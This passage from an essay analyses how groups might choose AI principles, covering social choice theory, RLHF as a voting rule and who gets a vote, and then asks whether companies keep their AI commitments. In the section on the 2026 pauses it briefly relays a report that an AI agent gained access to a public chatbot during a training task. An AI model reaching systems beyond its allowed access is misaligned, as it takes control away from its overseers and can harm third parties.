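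The last condition is the most controversial. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place on every ballot, violates it. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, with three voters and four options, B beats A by 11 points to 10. The voter who prefers A then moves B from second place to last, and A wins by 10 to 9, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better. Voters can easily cheat by misstating their rankings in this way. When critics raised this, Borda is said to have replied that his method was intended for honest people. Still, a group that looks only at A and B ignores information about how people compare them with everything else.

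Arrow showed that no voting rule can meet his conditions for every possible set of rankings, but many actual groups have rankings that cause no trouble. He also did not show that all rules are equally bad. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he took Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an illusion. The difficulty disappears when there are only two options. In a companion paper with the same main title, List and Pettit recall Kenneth May's 1952 proof that majority voting is the only rule for two options that meets a few basic conditions of fairness. A group can therefore vote fairly between a finished list of principles and no list, although somebody has to write the list first.

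### Scores, fewer disagreements and ties

One way round Arrow's theorem is to have people grade each principle from 0 to 10, then rank the principles by their median grade. This method meets versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades, a possibility Arrow recognised late in his life. But different people's grades are hard to compare, because one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 4.

The middle grade is also harder than the average to shift by exaggerating. Suppose three people would honestly give a principle 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. If the first person gives the principle 0 instead, the average falls to 4, but the middle grade stays at 6.

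Another solution is to vote on questions where the options have a natural order and people like each option less the further it is from their favourite. For example, a group might choose the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe from 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent and 0.01 per cent. If everyone's preferences follow this pattern and the number of voters is odd, majority voting produces no circle, and the middle voter's favourite wins. The encyclopedia cites evidence that discussion sometimes leads people's preferences to follow this pattern, so discussion can make a vote work better even if it doesn't produce agreement. But safety, privacy and openness have no natural order.

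A group can also accept ties. It could declare safety, privacy and openness equally important, which seems fair to the three voters, but the people who apply the list would then decide every conflict between those principles. More technically, the group could be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but still prefer A to C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if the other conditions still hold, power belongs to a subgroup whose members can each veto any group preference. If all voters have equal power, each has a veto, and a single objector can turn almost unanimous support into a tie.

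### The voting rule inside a chatbot

AI companies already combine people's judgments when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of replies, software learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the company trains its model to write replies that the software scores highly. If raters disagree because their values differ, this process has to favour some values over others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the training objective as a hidden ballot box.

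Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough scoring model, the standard method ranks replies exactly as a voting rule called the Borda count would. The more recent *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also treats this as established. A reply scores well if it usually beats a randomly chosen alternative, so the method tends to favour replies that few people mind over replies that some love and others hate. Many companies first reduce the raters' verdicts on each pair to a majority vote, which amounts to a different rule. Two companies could therefore hire the same raters and train models that behave differently.

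Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should choose the voting rule deliberately. They use an example of 23 ballots ranking three options to show how much the choice can matter. The options could be, for instance, a ban on superintelligence, a licensing system and a tax on risky systems.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
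|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ban | Licence | Tax |
| 4 | Ban | Tax | Licence |
| 9 | Licence | Tax | Ban |
| 4 | Tax | Ban | Licence |
| 2 | Tax | Licence | Ban |

A Borda count selects the tax, with 25 points to 24 for the licence and 20 for the ban. An instant runoff eliminates the tax, which has the fewest first choices, and the ban then beats the licence by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time, and here each option loses to one of the others. The method discards the narrowest victory, the ban's over the licence, so the licence wins. All three rules treat voters equally, so a company can't choose between them on fairness to voters alone.

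Under the Borda count, which awards points by rank, adding a slightly worse copy of an answer can make the original win. This is a particular problem in AI training, because a model can write the same answer in many slightly different ways. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a direct answer to a refusal, and someone adds a second refusal that everybody finds slightly worse than the first. The 60 now rank the direct answer first, and the other 40 rank it last. With two points for first place and one for second, the direct answer gets 120 points and the original refusal wins with 140. If a Borda count were used to choose principles, anyone drafting them could exploit this by submitting a slightly worse copy of the proposal they want to win.

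### Is universal alignment impossible?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) draws the much stronger conclusion from social choice theory that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". He relies on Arrow's theorem and on Amartya Sen's theorem about private choices.

In Sen's example, two people called Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and least wants it to go unread. If each person decides whether he reads it, Lewd reading it beats nobody reading it, and nobody reading it beats Prude reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the ranking is another circle. Mishra's example, about three statements on a political party, doesn't contain such a conflict, but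 that doesn't affect Sen's theorem.

Sen showed that no rule can always respect both private choices and unanimous preferences. But a given group's preferences may not conflict the way Prude's and Lewd's do, so this result doesn't support Mishra's conclusion that a model trained democratically will be misaligned with every user in some respect. A chatbot can also avoid slurs with one user and quote them for another who is studying racism, so many private preferences need no collective decision. Conflicts remain when people care about what the chatbot says to other people.

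His practical advice is better than his theorem suggests. He wants companies to publish their voting rules so that outsiders can check how a model's values came from its raters. He also recommends separate models for particular groups and tasks. Conitzer and colleagues consider separate models as well, comparing the idea to friends who split up when they can't agree on a restaurant, but they warn that AI systems with different goals might come into conflict. Separate models also can't settle choices that apply to everyone, since people who want nobody to build superintelligence gain nothing from a chatbot that agrees with them.

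The same problem can arise with a written constitution. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that its principles could act as voters, with a model's possible replies ranked separately by honesty, kindness and safety. Combining those rankings can also produce a circle. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to moral values in this way, because any given replies have only one ranking by honesty, whereas a person can change her mind. On her view, the voting rule therefore doesn't have to handle every imaginable ranking. She may be right, but even one circle would leave the model's developers to decide which principle to override.

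Newer work mostly looks for rules with known drawbacks. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) presents methods that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, and illustrates them with people's real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot replies and trolley problems. These methods could protect a minority that cares intensely about an issue, although somebody still has to set the limit. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) examines what happens when a rule is based on only a sample of people and issues, as in any survey of a thousand people, and reports both encouraging and discouraging results.

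### Who gets a vote

A voting rule needs a list of voters, and no vote can settle who should be on it. Suppose a country has 100 citizens, and its plan to build a powerful AI would also affect 80 foreigners. The citizens vote 60 to 40 against giving the foreigners a say. If the foreigners had also voted, all for their own inclusion, they would have won by 120 to 60. Each group of voters would endorse its own membership, so neither result can show which group should have voted.

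Philosophers call this the boundary problem. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius notes that they wrote very little about it before Robert Dahl and Frederick Whelan took it up in the 1980s. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, identifies three main answers, which give a say to everyone a decision affects, everyone subject to it, or people who share a nation or culture. *Defining the demos* (2012) argues instead that democracy is about people acting together, so only beings that can act as agents can have a vote, and that the more important question is what voters may do to everyone else.

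| Who should have a say | Foreigners | Future people | Farm animals | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | Yes | Yes, through representatives | Yes, through representatives | Yes, if they have interests |
| Everyone subject to the decision | Only if it binds them | Perhaps, if it will still bind them | Doubtful, since they cannot follow laws | Perhaps, if laws apply to them |
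| People who share a nation or culture | No | Perhaps, as future members | Probably not | Only if the community includes them |
| Agents, within limits on what they may do | Limits protect them | Limits protect them | Limits protect them | Possibly, if they are agents |

Giving a vote to everyone affected seems natural for superintelligence, which could affect everybody. But being affected by a decision doesn't always give someone a right to make it. Nozick imagined a woman choosing between four suitors. Her choice would matter a great deal to the men she rejected, but they have no right to vote on it. Giving a vote only to those bound by a decision avoids this problem, but it gives no say to the foreigners who lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, because the American order bound Anthropic and not its customers. Voting within nations is the easiest option to put into practice, since nations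 already exist, but it would let the voters of one rich country accept a risk for the whole world.

It is hard to decide how many votes future people should get. At about 130 million births a year, 130 billion people would be born in the next thousand years. If each of them had a vote through a representative, the eight billion people alive now would have about 6 per cent of the total and could never outvote the representatives. If future people get only a few votes, someone alive today has to choose the number, and the same problem arises with votes cast on behalf of chickens.

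Digital minds might be able to speak for themselves, but their owners could copy them. If every copy had a vote, a company could win an election by making a billion copies just before the vote. Conitzer and colleagues mention false-name-proofness, the condition that nobody gains by voting under several names. Copied minds would be harder to deal with than false names, because each copy might have interests of its own. Giving one vote to each original would stop the company, but it would be unfair to copies that had lived separate lives for fifty years.

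Limits on what voters may do look like a more promising way to protect beings that can't vote or that someone could mass-produce. A rule against torturing digital minds would protect a billion copies without giving any of them power over an election. But somebody has to agree on the limits, and at first that will mostly be people who can already vote.

Organisers could make the choice of electorate matter less by counting the same vote in several ways, for example among one country's citizens, among all the countries affected, and with extra votes for representatives of future people. If a principle passes every time, nobody has to decide which electorate is right. A ban on using AI to make bioweapons would probably pass every time. A pause in AI development might not, because even in the Western countries that Public First polled, only about half of people wanted one, and people in China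 and Vietnam are much more optimistic about AI.

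## Whether adopted principles are kept

A ban on AI-made bioweapons could pass every vote and still change nothing until companies and governments acted on it. Some principles do change behavior. For example, doctors ask for consent before they operate, and most would do so even if nobody checked.

### Why principles worked better in medicine

Many drafters of AI principles took medicine as their model. By 2019 their lists often resembled the four principles that medical students learn: respect the patient's choices, do good, avoid harm and be just. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, warned against celebrating this agreement, arguing that medicine's principles depend on four kinds of support that AI development largely lacked.

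Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. By contrast, a company that builds software for screening loan applicants owes its main duty to its shareholders. Its customer is the bank, and it may never deal with the applicants.

Medicine also has a long record of what good and bad practice look like. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847, and the current one gives detailed opinions on particular practices, while the codes for software engineers are short and theoretical. Hospitals use tested methods, such as ethics committees, to turn principles into routine, so doctors follow policies and rarely have to reason from principles. A negligent doctor can lose her licence and her livelihood, whereas a careless software engineer who is expelled from a professional body can keep working in most countries because he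 needs no licence.

Medicine's record is less reassuring than this comparison suggests. Mittelstadt mentions the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. The study ran from 1932 to 1972, and continued for 25 years after the Nuremberg Code made consent the first rule of research on human beings. It ended after a whistleblower went to the press, and Congress passed a law on human research two years later.

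Some of what Mittelstadt found missing in 2019 now exists. Methods have changed most. Leading companies publish rules for how their models should behave, test new models for dangerous skills, and set thresholds for stricter safeguards. The law has changed too. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes its reasons within 30 days, and the largest fine is $1 million per violation.

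OpenAI's duties have changed less. OpenAI declared in its 2018 Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but humanity can't sue to enforce that duty. In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, which must consider society as well as shareholders. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* points out that the board decides how to weigh those interests. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for weighing them badly. However, OpenAI's agreement with two state attorneys general requires directors to set aside shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety.

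Mittelstadt also suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, which would have given engineers a licence they could lose. Engineers at the leading companies still don't need one.

### Does reading a code change a decision?

The simplest way a principle could work is by changing the decisions of people who read it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half were told only that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest were told that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose one of two actions or "unsure"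 for each of 11 dilemmas based on real ones, such as whether to copy code onto a personal drive to finish it at home.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cut a diesel car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 43 per cent of those who had seen the code were willing to write such software, compared with 38 per cent of those who had not.

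The experiment was too small to prove that codes do nothing. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 27 percentage points or more. In a dilemma about intellectual property, 71 per cent of the professionals who had seen the code chose one of the options, against 50 per cent of those who had not, and that gap could be chance or a real effect. Emerson Murphy-Hill claimed only that the team was "unable to find any effect" when his university, NC State (2018), announced the result.

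Among the earlier studies of other occupations that McNamara and colleagues cite, six found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two found no significant effect. A much larger experiment tested a similar idea in 2018. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues had 25 laboratories repeat a well-known study in which people cheated less on a paid puzzle after recalling the Ten Commandments. Across thousands of participants, recalling them did not reduce cheating.

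Knowing about a real case may matter more. Nineteen of McNamara's students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would write the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would. Students who follow such news may already have been more careful. But they had also learned what getting caught can cost, since Volkswagen had paid about $30 billion by then. If that deterred them, it would fit a review of research cited by Mittelstadt, which found that a code's existence has no detectable effect on unethical behaviour, and that codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

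### Promises that companies rewrote

AI companies write their own codes, and they can change them. Three of the best-known promises in the industry now read very differently.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later position | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, and help it (2018) | Expect periods of collaboration before going further (2026) | It has to update its positions as it learns; no specific reason for omitting the promise |
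| Google | Build no weapons (2018) | Human oversight, and respect for international law and human rights (2025) | Global competition, in which democracies should lead |
| Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards fall behind (2023) | No promise to pause without a significant lead over competitors (2026) | If careful developers stop alone, careless ones set the pace |

OpenAI made the most unusual promise. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety, so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that came close to building AGI before it did. This would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented this clause and a cap on investors' returns as ways to align OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome.

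Altman's five principles of April 2026 don't include the Charter's promise to step aside. He expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further", but he doesn't say what would trigger this cooperation or who would decide when it begins. Desmarais (2026) concludes in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That may go too far, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June, although OpenAI (2026) had by then described its work as guided by the five new principles. If the old clause has lapsed, Altman has already fallen short of his promise to be open about why OpenAI's principles change, because he gave no reason for dropping it.

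Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have honoured the clause. OpenAI would have judged for itself whether a rival was "value-aligned" and how close it had come, so the trigger was less specific than it looked.

A cap on investors' returns is hard to keep once a company depends on those investors. OpenAI's cap let Microsoft earn up to 100 times its first investment. In late 2024, according to Mint, investors provided another $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without caps. OpenAI restructured a year later.

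OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, shows that the company cut almost everything else too, leaving one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. That sentence is close to the mission in the 2018 Charter, so the removal is weaker evidence than it seems that OpenAI's priorities changed. The Decoder raises a more practical doubt about the new principles, noting that Altman wants democratic processes to decide key questions about AI while AI companies spend millions on lobbying through political action committees.

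In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used the company's AI to analyse footage from military drones. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to build weapons or other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change by citing a global competition for leadership in AI. They said companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other things. The new wording about oversight and international law permits many weapons.

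Google's original pledge was substantive, because keeping it meant giving up military work. But Mittelstadt had warned that a company's reputation is at risk only while the public remembers the issue. Employees had also lost influence. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

Anthropic's policy changed how the company acted for a while. In May 2025 the company added stricter security and stronger filters against chemical and biological weapons to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for them. The February 2026 version of the policy replaced the promise to pause with published safety goals and risk reports. Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one company could leave the most careless developers in the lead. This is a serious concern, but Anthropic also had competitors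 when it made the promise in 2023, and the promise could only matter when pausing would hurt the company.

In the same month, Anthropic kept a different commitment despite serious consequences. It refused to let the US military use Claude without restrictions, objecting to mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February, as Desmarais reports. Some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude, so Anthropic also gained some customers. No law or auditor had required the refusal. Perhaps the company could bear losing government contracts more easily than falling behind other AI developers.

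### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord fits on one page, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

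Under the accord, each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but he also called it "self-policing", which is more accurate. A company that left would face no legal penalty.

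The outside auditor could be the most useful part of the accord. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint the auditor and that the companies have not committed to a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

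An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that audits are more reliable when auditors are independent of the companies they check. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of plants, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned the auditors themselves, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and that the plants then polluted less. Under the accord, AI companies can choose and pay their auditors, much as the other plants did.

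By early December the companies had shown little public evidence of compliance. Officials met them on 3 December to set dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They agreed only to "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. The dates are still useful because, from January, journalists and legislators can ask each company who its auditor is.

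### How Europe's guidelines became law

The European Union began with voluntary guidelines but later went further. A group of experts appointed by the European Commission published the guidelines in 2019. They were based on respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which roughly means that people can find out how a system reaches its decisions. They also included seven requirements that were more concrete, such as human oversight and accountability.

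Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, called the result "ethics washing". He had helped draft red lines, uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and complained that the final text no longer treated them as non-negotiable. The red lines included autonomous weapons and social scoring, in which a state rates citizens by their behaviour.

Five years later the EU turned one of these red lines into law. The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans social scoring, and companies that break the ban can be fined up to 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The Act does not cover military systems, so it contains no ban on autonomous weapons. Its preamble cites the experts' seven requirements, and several of them reappear as duties for high-risk systems.

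The guidelines gave legislators some of their vocabulary, but they were probably not the main reason for the law. Ursula von der Leyen had promised legislation on AI in July 2019 as a candidate for president of the Commission, and the EU already had a model in its data protection law. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 also led Parliament and the member states to add detailed rules for general-purpose models.

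This history supports the view that a vague principle can lead to a precise one, provided that a legislature writes the precise version into law. Laws can be weakened too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but it needed Parliament and the member states to agree, whereas a company can replace its own policy immediately.

### Why companies paused in 2026

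OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026, and neither said a law had required it. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman co-wrote in November, OpenAI said the suspension had hurt it competitively and that it did not know whether other developers kept to comparable standards.

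InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays a report by the news site TechCrunch that linked OpenAI's pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an AI agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. The incidents were therefore probably the main cause. OpenAI had promised careful development since 2018, but it paused after something had visibly gone wrong. Its principles may still have contributed to the decision, because a company that cared less about safety might have fixed the fault and carried on.

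Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and told TechCrunch that the decision did not depend on any safety incidents. If so, it chose to hold back months after weakening its promise to do so. This does not necessarily show that the promise was unnecessary, because Anthropic was also campaigning for legislation on the pace of AI development, and the delay may have helped its political case. Without a published rule for the delay, outsiders also could not tell whether six weeks was long enough or hold Anthropic to a longer delay.

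### Triggers, checkers and the cost of leaving

Commitments seem most likely to be kept when they have a specific trigger, outsiders can check compliance, and leaving has consequences. OpenAI's latest proposal shows how hard it is to write a good trigger. The company wants developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set level of ability, measured partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

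That is more precise than promising to deal with "serious" problems. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that developers' scores are hard to compare, and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. According to InfoCom, outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. If only the company can measure the trigger, it in effect decides when the limits apply. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce them.

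The size of a penalty matters as much as what triggers it. Suppose a company with annual sales of $20 billion could gain $100 million by skipping a safety duty, and has an even chance of getting caught. Under a voluntary accord, it risks only embarrassment. Under California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation, its expected loss would be $500,000. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of turnover, which for this company is $600 million. Its expected loss could then reach $300 million, more than it would gain by skipping the duty. But if weak auditing cut the chance of detection to one in ten, the expected loss would be at most $60 million, less than the gain.

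Penalties of this kind do nothing about rivals in countries that have not adopted the rule, and such rivals were Anthropic's reason for giving up its pledge. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with a similar problem. Governments agreed that by the end of the 1990s they would halve their use of the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer. They also agreed to report their figures and to restrict trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Staying out was expensive, so countries that cut production had less reason to fear that others would take over the market. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the world has since phased out nearly all of these chemicals.

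An agreement on AI would probably be harder to keep than the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. Chemical companies could develop and sell substitute refrigerants, but a company that agrees not to build a more capable AI model may have nothing comparable to sell instead.
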